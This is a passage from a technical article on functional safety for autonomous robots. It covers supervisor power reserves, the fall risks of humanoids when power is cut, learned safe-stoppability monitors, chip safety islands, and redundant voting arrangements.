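A widely available converter that accepts 18 to 75 V would prevent the brownout in the 48 V example by keeping the supervisor running at 38 V. The converter would still fail at 8 V during the short circuit or if the battery disconnected, and 82 V would exceed its upper limit. The stored energy keeps the supervisor running in the first two cases, and a clamping circuit on the motors' supply has to prevent the overvoltage.

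Isolation works in both directions. If the supervisor's board short-circuits, its converter limits the current or its fuse melts, so the battery voltage hardly changes. The policy's computer keeps running, but the robot stops because it no longer has the supervisor's permission to move.

### Sizing the reserve

The capacitor has to supply a power P for a time t while its voltage falls from V₁ to V₂. The energy it releases is ½C(V₁² − V₂²), so the capacitance it needs is

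C = 2Pt / (V₁² − V₂²)

Suppose the supervisor's board, sensor and permission output together use 10 W, and the board works down to 18 V. Running them for 0.5 s takes 5 J. To supply that while discharging from 24 V to 18 V, a capacitor needs a capacitance of 2 × 5 / (24² − 18²), or about 0.04 F.

A real design needs more capacitance. If the circuits behind the capacitor waste 15 per cent of the energy, and the capacitor may start 20 per cent below its rated value and lose another 30 per cent with age, the rated value should be about 0.08 F. Ten 1 F supercapacitors in series provide 0.1 F and can withstand about 27 V.

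A half-second reserve could bridge a dip as long as the robot bicycle's power peak, which lasted about 0.25 s, but it is too short for the board to supervise the warehouse robot's whole stop. Braking from 1.5 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 0.75 s, or nearly 0.8 s with the drives' reaction time, so the board needs about 0.064 F before any allowance for losses and ageing. To stay on for the 20 seconds that the policy's module takes to restart, it would need 1.6 F, and a small battery would be more practical.

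The reserve also needs regular tests, because a worn-out capacitor has no effect on the robot until the main supply fails. If the reserve developed such a fault once in 100,000 hours on average and someone tested it once a year, it would be unavailable 4.4 per cent of the time. Daily tests would reduce this to 0.012 per cent. The board can run the test automatically while the robot stands with its brakes applied, by switching off its converter for 0.1 s and measuring the voltage. A healthy 0.04 F capacitor falls from 24 to 22.9 V under the 10 W load, and one that has lost half its capacitance falls to 21.8 V. If the voltage falls too far, the supervisor withholds permission until someone replaces the capacitor.

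### Weight and faults of a second battery

A second battery adds weight, but it can be small if it powers only the supervisor. *ToddlerBot* lists a 215 g battery with a capacity of 2,000 mAh, or about 30 Wh at 14.8 V, which could run a 10 W supervisor for nearly three hours. The battery's weight is negligible on a 200 kg warehouse robot.

The faults that a second battery adds are a better reason to hesitate. It can catch fire or go flat unnoticed. It needs a charger, and if it charges from the main battery, a fault in the charger can damage both. If both batteries charge at the same dock, a robot that spends the weekend away from it may start the week with both nearly empty. Cold also weakens both at once, so the second battery is not fully independent of the first.

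Giving the supervisor its own battery can also defeat an existing safety feature. When the supervisor and the drives share one battery, switching off the main power also removes the signal that permits the drives to run. A supervisor with its own battery stays on and may keep sending that signal to unpowered drives. When someone switches the main power back on, the drives start up with permission already present, and the robot may move. The supervisor therefore has to withdraw the signal whenever main power is lost, and require a person to release the robot again.

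For the warehouse robot, a wide-range isolated converter and a capacitor are probably a better choice than a second battery. The robot already stops if both computers lose power, provided that its brakes engage and its permission stays off. The capacitor lets the supervisor keep running through short dips and monitor the stop, with far less stored energy than a battery and fewer ways to fail. A second battery suits a machine that must keep working after the main supply fails, such as a legged robot that needs power to lower itself safely.

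## Robots that fall when power is cut

Suppose a two-legged humanoid takes over the warehouse robot's job, with the same watchdog and the same stop wire to its drives. If the supervisor stops signaling while the humanoid is mid-step, the permission ends and the motors lose torque. The robot falls, possibly onto the person the supervisor was meant to protect.

ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The term covers two-legged robots, four-legged ones and robots that balance on wheels.

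Spring-applied brakes on every joint would not prevent the fall, because a robot that freezes between two steps topples like a statue. If its centre of mass is at height h above the edge of the foot it tips over, and it starts from a small lean θ₀, the lean grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g / h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With h = 1 m, a lean of 2° grows to 2.1° after 0.1 s, 5° after 0.5 s and 23° after one second. Another controller therefore has a few tenths of a second to take over. A computer that needs 20 s to restart is no help.

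The fall can release more energy than a collision with the warehouse robot. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 m, the fall would release about 1,000 J, more than four times the warehouse robot's energy at full speed.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit whose safety controller was outside the robot, so the robot fell when it lost communication with the controller. The company then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop.

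### What the stop needs

A controlled stop makes the humanoid depend on the five shared resources again, this time after the supervisor has done its job.

| Resource | Why the humanoid needs it during the stop |
|---|---|
| GPU | It may run the neural network that balances the robot |
| Processor and operating system | They have to start the balance program on time in every cycle |
| Clock | The program calculates joint speeds from positions and elapsed time |
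| Network | It carries joint positions in and motor commands out |
| Power supply | The motors need current to place a foot, brake the body and hold it up |

The power supply may be weakest during a hard stop, which can draw enough current to cause a brownout. The robot also still needs these resources after it stops walking, because a humanoid has to keep balancing while it stands. It reaches a lasting safe state only once it is sitting or otherwise supported.

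Losing permission should therefore start a fallback controller instead of triggering STO. The new danger is that the fallback controller could fail while the motors are still powered. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and in such a case a fall may do less harm than continued movement. A separate timer could cut the torque if the robot has not stopped within a few seconds, but its designer would have to decide in advance when falling is better than moving.

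Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". They work for Siemens, which makes much of the safety equipment they used. They built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, and monitored the cell's open side with a light curtain. When someone interrupts the beams, a safety controller sends the robot a stop message by radio, and the robot should come to a balanced standstill.

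Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess everything up to the point where the message leaves the safety controller. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, the remaining step is equally easy to assess because two switches cut the power. On the G1, the message goes to a program on the onboard Linux computer, which has no safety rating and also runs the balancing policy. That program then signals the policy to stop. The researchers do not claim a safety level for this last step, where a kernel crash could make an otherwise well-designed chain fail.

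### Safe-stoppable states

Even if all the hardware works, a humanoid cannot stop safely from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the states from which it can. For a state x at the moment of the stop request, let

V(x) = P(the robot reaches its final pose within T_max and does nothing unsafe on the way)

Here "unsafe" means a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. A state is safe-stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. V depends on both the fallback controller and the robot's position, so a better controller makes more states safe-stoppable.

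The fallback controller in their experiments brings the G1 to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default posture. It can start from any task, but it has no information about nearby obstacles. It is also a trained policy, unlike the simple controller in the original Simplex pattern.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, the monitor, to estimate it. Their method, PRISM, works in a loop.

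1. The robot performs its task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and release it.
2. The researchers select moments from this run, start a simulation from each one and let the fallback controller stop the robot.
3. They label each state safe or unsafe according to the result, and train the monitor on the labels.
4. They find the kinds of states that the monitor misjudges most, take more samples there from new runs and train it again.

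The loop needs fewer samples because most moments are easy to judge. After 54 simulated runs, PRISM had used 7,339 samples and recognised 87.9 per cent of the unstoppable states. Sampling the same number of runs evenly took 12,564 samples and recognised 89.2 per cent.

### The monitor's error rates

A monitor can wrongly reject a stoppable state, which makes the robot stop or slow down needlessly. It can also accept an unstoppable one, and the mistake may become apparent only when someone presses the stop button. The table gives results from several of the researchers' tests of monitors trained on different data.

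| Test | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 54 runs with PRISM | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, strictest threshold | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| Simulation, floor with more friction | 91.5% | 74.7% |
| States recorded on a real G1 | 70.0% | 94.1% |

Friction had the largest effect of the physical changes Sun and colleagues tested. They explain that when a foot cannot slip a little, the robot's forward motion tips it around the edge of the foot. Their monitor had not learned this kind of failure and missed a quarter of the unstoppable states.

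The last row comes from five runs that the monitor had not seen. The researchers recorded a real robot's states, replayed them in the simulator and ran the fallback controller there, so the stops were simulated. The 94.1 per cent therefore measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator, which may be wrong about a real stop.

About 35 per cent of the states in the training data from the real robot were unstoppable. If the test runs had the same share, the monitor would raise an alarm in roughly half of all states and still miss about 2 in every 100. A robot that stopped at each alarm would get very little done.

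In most of the unsafe outcomes in simulation, the robot also did not fall. Its legs typically stayed still while its upper body hit something, because the fallback controller moved the arms without accounting for obstacles. This explains why the monitor rated picking up and putting down objects as the riskiest phases and steady walking as the safest. The error rates are useful for a robot working at a conveyor but are weak evidence about a robot that has to stop mid-step.

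Recognising more than 99 per cent of unstoppable states does not show that a monitor meets SIL 2, the second-lowest safety level in IEC 61508, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. They reached that figure only in simulation, at a threshold that rejected 38 per cent of the stoppable states. A safety level also applies to the whole function, including sensors, computers and the fallback controller. When a function has to act often or continuously, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a share of correctly sorted states cannot be converted into such a rate. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, later described this approach as giving a probabilistic confidence "rather than a certifiable guarantee".

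### Which computer runs the fallback controller?

V assumes that the fallback controller can run undisturbed. If the event that triggers the stop can also disable that controller, the probability of a safe stop is

P(safe stop) = V(x) · P(fallback controller works | stop requested)

A state with V = 0.99 is of little use if the stop request came because the only computer crashed. As with the supervisor's availability, an engineer cannot use the controller's average uptime as the second factor.

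Sun and colleagues do not specify which hardware runs the monitor or the fallback controller, and they report no test in which the policy's computer failed. If all three programs share that computer, its loss leaves the robot with neither a warning nor a way to stop. A monitor alone on a separate board could detect the loss but would have no working controller to switch to. The fallback controller most needs its own hardware, along with direct connections to the joint drives and balance sensors. The researchers also leave connecting the monitor's output to the logic that switches between controllers for future work.

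*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates, when a stop request arrives, whether the G1 can still stop upright. If not, the system switches the joints to damping, in which the motors resist movement, and lets the robot fall. It permits an upright stop only if two separate estimates have both been favourable over several consecutive control steps.

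In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. Its limit was about 2 to 3 m/s. The system wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the states from which the robot would fall, and 99.78 per cent of its approvals were correct. If these figures all come from the same test, they imply that it approved only about two thirds of the states from which the robot could have stopped. In the other third, it would have made the robot fall unnecessarily. This caution makes sense if an attempted stop is much more dangerous than a damped fall, but the two may be about equally dangerous to a person beside the robot.

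The tests also included five movements on a real G1. The stopping policy sends speed commands to an existing walking network, so that network and the computer running it must also keep working.

### A second balance controller

A robot that must not fall has to be fail-operational, meaning its balance control must keep working after a fault. Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues point out in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems* that such a system has no safe state it can simply enter when something fails. However, a humanoid only has to stay upright long enough to sit down, and does not have to finish its task.

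The most capable solution is a second balance controller on its own computer. Dörr and colleagues measured how quickly a takeover can happen, though they used a laboratory system modelled on a car with two electric wheel motors rather than a humanoid. Each motor had its own controller. A small unit between the controllers stored each one's latest internal values and checked every millisecond whether it still responded correctly. If a response was wrong or missing, the unit signalled the other controller to take over from the stored values.

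The researchers cut the supply voltage of one controller 300 times in each configuration. With 256 bits of stored values and a 4 ms control cycle, the unit took at most 1.380 ms to detect the failure and another 3.187 ms to take over, so the motor was without control for at most 4.567 ms. They estimated that the car could tolerate 50 to 100 ms.

A humanoid leaning by 2° would hardly move in 5 ms, so the takeover is probably fast enough. The second controller then has the harder task of starting mid-step and working out where the next foot should go. If it is simpler than the main policy, it can recover from fewer states, and the policy has to walk more cautiously to stay within them. A monitor like that of Sun and colleagues would have to be retrained for this controller, because V depends on the controller.

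Another assumption in the experiment was that at most one controller fails at a time. On a humanoid with one battery, a brownout could stop both, so the second controller and the motors each need their own energy reserve. The half-second reserve for a 10 W supervisor holds about 5 J, which would power motors drawing 500 W for only 10 ms.

### A stored crouch or a controlled collapse

A cheaper solution stores a movement in each joint drive, and together these movements lower the robot into a crouch. If the drives receive no command for, say, 50 ms, they carry out the crouch without the main computer. Each drive needs a small processor, and the drives have to start at nearly the same time.

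Each drive measures the angle of its own joint but not whether the robot is tipping, so a crouch that works with both feet on the floor may fail in mid-step. The main computer could reduce this problem by sending the drives an updated plan for the next second with every command. If the computer crashed, the drives would still have a plan that suited the robot's last known position. However, they could not react to a push, and the plan would be bad if the policy's estimate of the robot's balance was already wrong.

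Lowering the body takes little battery energy because gravity supplies most of the energy needed, but the braking motors can cause an overvoltage if the battery has disconnected. Lowering the centre of mass of a 129 kg robot by 0.4 m releases about 500 J. If only a tenth of that energy reached 0.01 F of capacitors charged to 48 V, their voltage would rise to about 111 V.

A robot that cannot stay standing may still be able to control how it collapses. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, according to the company's founder David Reger in Mint, the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building, which would keep the fall close to its feet. This is a manufacturer's claim, and Reger's description does not make clear whether the collapse works after a complete loss of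 power.

Short-circuiting a motor's windings makes the motor resist rotation. In a robot with suitable drives, a switch that closes when power is cut could therefore slow the joints as they fold. Safe torque off (STO) alone leaves the windings open, so it does not provide this resistance.

### A wider base, or nobody nearby

A robot on a wide wheeled base does not need to balance. Yuzhe Qin, co-founder of the robot maker Dexmate, is quoted in Mint as saying of its wheeled machines, "It will not fall." The company puts the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low.

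Qin's claim needs a limit on braking. A robot on wheels begins to tip when its deceleration exceeds

a = g · b / h

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.3 m and h = 0.5 m, the limit is 5.9 m/s². If the robot raises a heavy load and h becomes 1 m, the limit falls to 2.9 m/s², still above the warehouse robot's 2 m/s². A designer can meet such a limit, and the base stays upright when the power fails. In exchange, it cannot climb stairs and needs more floor space.

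Four legs give a robot a wider base than two, but they can still fold when the motors lose torque.

The remaining option is to keep people away. Agility has put every Digit it has deployed behind barriers. People have to be kept beyond the robot's reach when it falls. Digit 5 can reach up to 2.2 m, so if it fell with an arm raised, it could hit someone more than 2 m from its feet. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and the robot needs one second to sit down, a light curtain would have to be about 3.8 m away. A gate that stays locked until the robot has sat down needs less space, and it also stays locked if the robot's computer fails.

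| Option | The main computer fails | The battery disconnects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second balance controller | Should stay upright | Falls without a reserve for the motors | Must take over in mid-step |
| Stored crouch in the drives | Crouches, may topple | Falls without a reserve for the drives | Cannot react to a push |
| Controlled collapse | Collapses near its feet | Collapses if the damping needs no power | Can still hit someone close by |
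| Wide wheeled base | Stops upright | Stops upright if the brakes engage | No stairs |
| Barrier | Falls away from people | Falls away from people | No shared workspace |

The wide base is the best choice for flat warehouse floors because it makes cutting power safe again, which run-on-permission depends on. If the job requires legs, a barrier is the only option in the table that does not depend on predicting the fall. A second controller with its own power would be a reason to reconsider the barrier, but only after tests that cut the main computer's power at every phase of a step.

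### ISO 25785-1 and the makers' positions

No published ISO standard yet covers robots that fall when power is cut. According to the proposal for one, which the British trade association MTA has put online, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

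ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, which sells robot components and takes part in the working group. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so each company might be free to choose among the five options above.

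By June 2026, ISO had circulated the text for comment as a committee draft. Mint reports that the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. It will apply only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots into applications.

China is planning mandatory rules. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, an article from the state news agency Xinhua, that the industry ministry invited comments in December on proposals to write several national standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety.

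Agility plans early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, at least six months before the ISO standard is due. The robot is meant to work near people without barriers, and a separate safety controller will make it stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and now leads some of the work on it. The company can contribute useful experience, including from its own robot's falls, but it also has an interest in requirements that Digit can meet.

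David Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for specialised machines. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, he warns that a power failure, a defect or a software error can make a humanoid fall, and that a falling machine of more than 30 kg is a physical hazard. He adds that a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, each a possible source of failure. The G1 has 29, so his figure is far too high for at least that robot. His warning about falls holds despite his commercial interest, since Agility reports the same problem with its own product.

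## Where to place the safety channel and how many to build

The warehouse robot can stop safely without power, so its designers have more freedom than the designers of a humanoid about where to run the supervisor. They can run it on Linux beside the policy, in a hypervisor partition, on a safety island (the part of a chip reserved for safety functions), or on a separate safety controller. A safety controller is a small computer that runs only safety functions, usually on two processors that check each other.

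### Four placements compared

In the table, the supervisor is assumed to be the geometric check, which compares laser scanner distances with the braking distance. The separate controller has its own scanner, a stop wire to the drives and its own converter on the robot's battery. "Partly separate" means the supervisor has its own share of the resource, or doesn't use it, but a fault can still reach it through something it shares with the policy.

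| Placement | GPU | Processor and operating system | Clock | Network | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same operating system | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Hypervisor partition | Partly separate | Partly separate | Shared | Partly separate | Shared |
| Safety island on the same chip | Partly separate | Separate | Separate | Partly separate | Partly separate |
| Separate safety controller | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Partly separate |

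The hypervisor and the island are only "partly separate", even though the geometric check never uses a GPU, because clearing a serious GPU fault can require a reboot of the whole module, which may stop the check too. The island's network entry depends on how the scanner is connected. If the scanner connects directly to the island, the check receives its own measurements of the aisle. If the distances come through a Linux driver, the island can only check what Linux passes on.

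Even the separate controller draws on the robot's one battery.

### The island and the microcontroller in IGX Thor

IGX Thor is NVIDIA's family of industrial computers for robots and medical devices. NVIDIA says the family's T5000 module fits the same carrier board as the Jetson Thor module, so the warehouse robot's designers could switch to it fairly easily. In a June 2026 product brief, NVIDIA describes the chip's safety island as a redundant set of processors with onboard memory and its own power rail and clocks. The island also has its own input and output and is physically isolated from the main processors, according to NVIDIA's launch announcement.

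The best public description of such an island covers the older Orin chip. According to NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*, the Orin island has four pairs of processor cores. Both cores in a pair run the same instructions in lockstep, and the hardware compares their results. This catches a random fault in one core but misses a programming error, because both cores make the same mistake. The island has its own crystal and 3 MB of shared memory, plus a small amount of memory at each core. That is ample for a laser scanner's distances, but a neural network with 25 million one-byte weights would need 25 MB. The network that recognises people therefore has to stay on the GPU.

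IGX Thor can also have a safety microcontroller, a separate chip on the carrier board that monitors faults and triggers a safe response. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the larger board kit includes this chip but the T5000 module does not, so a robot maker who buys only the module has to add one to its own board. NVIDIA's *SMCU NFW* identifies the chip in the developer kits as a Renesas part.

NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* shows how such a microcontroller works with DRIVE Thor, the automotive version. Every millisecond, the microcontroller checks an error pin that a healthy chip keeps switching between two voltages. It treats a pin stuck at either one as a fault, so it can detect a dead chip. Every 10 ms, it exchanges a status message with the island. On the older IGX Orin, the microcontroller is always on and controls the power supply's enable pins, according to NVIDIA's *Safety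 MCU*, so it could switch off the rest of the computer.

NVIDIA offers two software configurations, both in early access. The first runs Linux on the main processors and small real-time operating systems on the island and the microcontroller. The second adds a hypervisor that divides the main processors between Linux, for AI and ordinary applications, and QNX, a real-time operating system with a long history in certified products. Designers can use QNX to run checks that are too large for the island but should survive a Linux crash. In the first configuration, checks that large have to run on Linux alongside the policy.

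### Documented, claimed and restricted

NVIDIA's public material on the island ranges from technical documentation to sales claims, and some of the documentation describes related chips.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An uncorrectable memory error leads to a system reset | Technical documentation for IGX Thor |
| The island and the main processors exchange data through main memory | Technical documentation for DRIVE Thor |
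| The main boot software loads the island's programs | Technical documentation for Orin |
| The island has its own input and output, power rail and clocks | Product brief and announcement for IGX Thor |
| The chip has over 22,000 safety mechanisms | Announcement for IGX Thor |
| How to use IGX Thor and its software in a safety system | Application note under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Reference design for adding a safety microcontroller | Available only on approval |

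A designer cannot tell from a count of 22,000 mechanisms which faults they miss. In its brief, NVIDIA rates the chip's handling of random hardware faults as compatible with up to SIL 2, and the island's as compatible with SIL 3. These ratings describe what the parts can support, and a robot can still be unsafe if its designer uses the parts badly.

The restrictions can slow down a small company. In the forum thread *Request for NVIDIA IGX T5000 Safety MCU Reference Design Files*, a developer asks for the microcontroller's reference design and says the recommended power chip does not seem to match the voltages in NVIDIA's design guide. NVIDIA's staff pass the request to another team, and the developer later writes that nobody has followed up.

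For a supervisor, the most important open question is whether the island keeps running while the rest of the chip resets. According to NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, if two bits flip in the same small block of main memory, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. The island then triggers a system reset, and the boot software excludes the damaged page of memory. Linux and QNX both stop, even if the damaged page belonged to the policy. The document doesn't specify whether the island stops too. On DRIVE Thor, the external microcontroller suspends its status messages with the island during such a reset and monitors only the error pin, which suggests but doesn't prove that the island is unavailable.

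The Orin island also cannot start on its own. It has no persistent memory, so the main boot software must first load its programs. If Thor works the same way, damaged boot storage would disable both the policy and the supervisor.

Other makers' islands differ on both points. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* states that the island in the company's Jacinto chips can keep working when the main part crashes, hangs or needs a reset. In another of its chip families, however, a boot loader in the main part has to reconfigure the separate safety domain after certain serious errors (Texas Instruments, 2020). The term "safety island" therefore guarantees very little, and a designer has to find out what starts the island and what resets it.

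### What an island still shares

An island with its own power, clocks and connections still shares the silicon, package, board, cooling and incoming supply with the policy.

The shared silicon and package come first because nothing outside the chip can separate the supervisor from the policy at that level. A voltage spike that destroys the GPU may also damage the safety island a few millimetres away. The T5000 module connects to its carrier board through one 699-pin connector, so vibration that loosens it can cut off both programs.

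One metal plate carries away the module's heat, which can reach 130 W. If dust blocks the fan, heat from the policy's GPU work also reaches the island. The hardware can slow the main processors to limit the heat, but if the chip gets hot enough, it shuts down completely.

The policy's workload can make the incoming power supply fail. NVIDIA's *Power and Performance* describes a small IGX Thor developer kit with a 140 W power adapter. If the kit draws too much current, the adapter cuts power to the whole device, including the island and the microcontroller on the carrier board. NVIDIA slows the processors at 168 W to prevent this. A robot would use its own converter instead of a desktop adapter, but a single converter for the whole board would create the same dependence.

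In a run-on-permission design, most of these faults only stop the robot. The exceptions are faults that leave the permission output stuck on or make the check wrong. An external microcontroller protects against many of these because it has its own silicon, provided it can remove the permission without relying on the island.

Lala and Harper set a stricter standard in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994). They define a fault-containment region as a group of components that keeps working whatever fault occurs outside it. The region needs independent power and clocks, and its connections must survive a short circuit to the highest voltage present. They considered this impractical for a single chip or even a board, and thought a whole computer was the realistic size for a region. A modern safety island may now meet the requirements for a separate power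 rail and clock crystal, but electrical isolation is still hard to achieve between two parts of the same piece of silicon.

### The case for each side

The strongest argument for integration is that it gives the safety supervisor more context, which reduces needless stops. Mint quotes Amit Goel, who works on robotics at NVIDIA, as saying that the safety system and the system doing the robot's work must communicate "often and with much higher context". A supervisor that has the policy's planned path does not have to stop the robot for a person standing beside that path. If the supervisor can also distinguish people from objects, it can let the robot drive close to a pallet.

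Integration also reduces delay. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 6.2 MB and takes 50 ms to cross a 1 Gbit/s network, during which the robot travels 7.5 cm. Two programs on one chip can read the same copy in memory. A safety island can also receive reports of memory and voltage faults inside the chip, whereas an external controller may detect only a missing heartbeat.

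Using fewer boards, cables and connectors saves weight and money, and connectors are a common source of faults. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Paula Jones of the chip maker Infineon expects robots, like cars, to move towards a central computer with smaller units for parts such as the arm. She says the benefits include smaller modules and easier software updates.

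A second computer removes common causes of failure and makes safety easier to prove. An engineer has to show that the scanner, controller, stop wire and drives work, and that the policy's computer cannot damage or override them. The company can then replace the GPU or retrain the policy every month without repeating most of the analysis. With a safety island, a change to the boot software, memory layout or power circuit may require the engineer to revisit the safety argument, and some of the evidence is confidential.

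The delay argument is also weaker when the check is simple. A thousand two-byte distances cross a 100 Mbit/s link in about 0.16 ms. Rich context also has a drawback, because a supervisor that trusts the policy's planned path depends on the policy's software. If the policy reports a left turn but the robot drives straight, that supervisor may ignore a person ahead.

Separation is the better choice for the warehouse robot because a small controller adds little weight to a 200 kg machine. Integration is easier to justify on a small drone, or where a safety function needs camera images.

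### A detector that can only tighten limits

Splitting the supervisor combines the two approaches. The separate channel sets a speed limit, the GPU-based detector can only lower it, and the permitted speed is

v = min(v_scanner, v_detector)

If no fresh message arrives from the detector, the controller sets v_detector to a low default, such as 0.5 m/s. It ignores any request to go faster than the scanner's limit.

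This arrangement is safe only if the scanner's limits already protect a person whom the detector misses. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at speed w. With a total reaction time t and a deceleration a, the robot needs a clear distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2a) + w · (t + v / a)

The last term is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. The table gives the highest safe speeds for a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, with t = 0.17 s and a = 2 m/s² as in the earlier example. The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s.

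| Distance to the nearest object | If the object stands still | If it is a person walking towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.81 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.11 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.50 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 2.3 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

Using the middle column for the scanner and relying on the detector to add clearance for people would make the detector the only real protection, even though it can only tighten limits. If the detector missed a person walking towards the robot, the robot would start to react at 0.82 m and hit the person at about 1.3 m/s.

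The scanner should therefore use the right-hand column for everything in its path. Approaching a shelf from 2.3 m to 0.3 m then takes about 4.6 s instead of 1.4 s. In return, the designer can treat the detector as an extra. It can slow the robot early for a person half hidden behind a rack, and a GPU crash delays the robot but does not remove the protection. If an extra three seconds per shelf is too long, the designer has to let the detector raise the limit, and the detector then needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the safety channel.

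Agility Robotics may be dividing the work in a similar way. NVIDIA reports that the company is building IGX Thor into the human-detection system of its Digit robot, which also has a separate safety controller. This division protects people only to the extent that the controller can still act when the detector misses someone.

### One out of two and two out of three

Engineers name redundant arrangements by how many channels must signal a stop before the machine stops. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the robot. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the robot stops when at least two channels signal a stop.

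Suppose each channel misses a person with probability p and mistakes a pallet for a person with probability f, independently of the others. A one-out-of-two system fails to stop for a person only if both channels miss, with probability p², but it stops needlessly with probability 2f − f². For a two-out-of-three system, the probabilities are 3p² − 2p³ and 3f² − 2f³. The table assumes p = f = 0.001 and gives the results per million encounters. The last column also assumes that 2 per cent of each channel's misses have a common cause that affects every channel.

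| Arrangement | Missed stops | Needless stops | Missed stops with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One out of two | 1 | 1,999 | 21 |
| Two out of two | 1,999 | 1 | 1,979 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 3 | 23 |

If channels fail independently, a one-out-of-two arrangement nearly eliminates missed stops but doubles needless ones compared with a single channel. Two-out-of-three reduces both, so it suits machines that are expensive or dangerous to stop. If even a small share of failures have a common cause, the two arrangements miss almost the same number of stops, and removing that cause helps far more than adding a third channel.

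Two-out-of-three also needs a voter, a device that counts the demands. If a single voter fails to pass on one stop in 10,000, it adds about 100 missed stops per million, far more than the 3 that the channels miss. One-out-of-two needs no voter if each channel controls its own switch and the motor gets torque only while both switches are on, as with the two inputs of safe torque off (STO).

A shared power supply also undoes the gain. If three run-on-permission channels use one converter and it fails, all three permissions disappear and the robot stops needlessly, which the third channel was meant to prevent. If the converter instead produces an overvoltage that leaves all three outputs stuck on, voting cannot stop the robot.

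Voting can also discard the one correct answer. Suppose a forklift's fork is 5 cm above the floor, below the beams of two laser scanners, and only a camera detects it. Two-out-of-three voting overrules the camera, and the robot drives into the fork. Channels that detect different things should each be able to stop or slow the robot on their own.

### When redundancy makes a system worse

Lala and Harper, who built fault-tolerant computers for aircraft and submarines at Draper Laboratory, warn that early redundant systems could easily fail more often than a single computer. Redundancy by itself only adds parts that can fail. Whether the system survives depends on how it detects a faulty part, contains the damage and keeps the remaining channels consistent.

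The table above shows how bad management can cancel the benefit of extra channels. Suppose one channel in a two-out-of-three system gets stuck giving permission, and nobody notices. The robot then stops only if both remaining channels signal a stop, so the system behaves like two-out-of-two and misses 1,999 stops per million, about twice as many as a single channel would miss.

Detecting such a fault usually means comparing the channels, but correct channels can disagree. If two channels measure the robot's speed 20 ms apart while it brakes at 2 m/s², their readings differ by 0.04 m/s. A tolerance of 0.02 m/s would raise a false alarm at every stop, while 0.5 m/s would hide a serious error. Lala and Harper report that setting such thresholds caused considerable difficulty in the development of the F-16 fighter's flight controls.

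Designers prefer redundant channels that agree bit for bit, but that requires identical inputs, matching operations and close synchronisation. A faulty transmitter may deliver different values to different channels. A system needs at least four fault-containment regions to guarantee agreement despite one arbitrary fault of this kind. Managing the redundancy can use up to half of a computer's capacity. Identical channels also share their design errors, so the Space Shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written software as a backup for its four main ones.

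A robot that can safely stop avoids most of this work. Its two channels do not have to agree, because either one can stop the robot. Similarly, aircraft engine controllers typically have two computers, and if one fails, the engine shuts down because the aircraft has another engine. A humanoid cannot safely stop balancing, so its balance controller needs the more complicated kind of redundancy.

### The dual-RK3588 prototype

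*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes an inexpensive two-channel system that uses two Rockchip RK3588 chips, which are processors with a built-in accelerator for neural networks. During design, a language model helped turn safety rules into a formula for the required distance. Ordinary code evaluates the formula while the robot runs.

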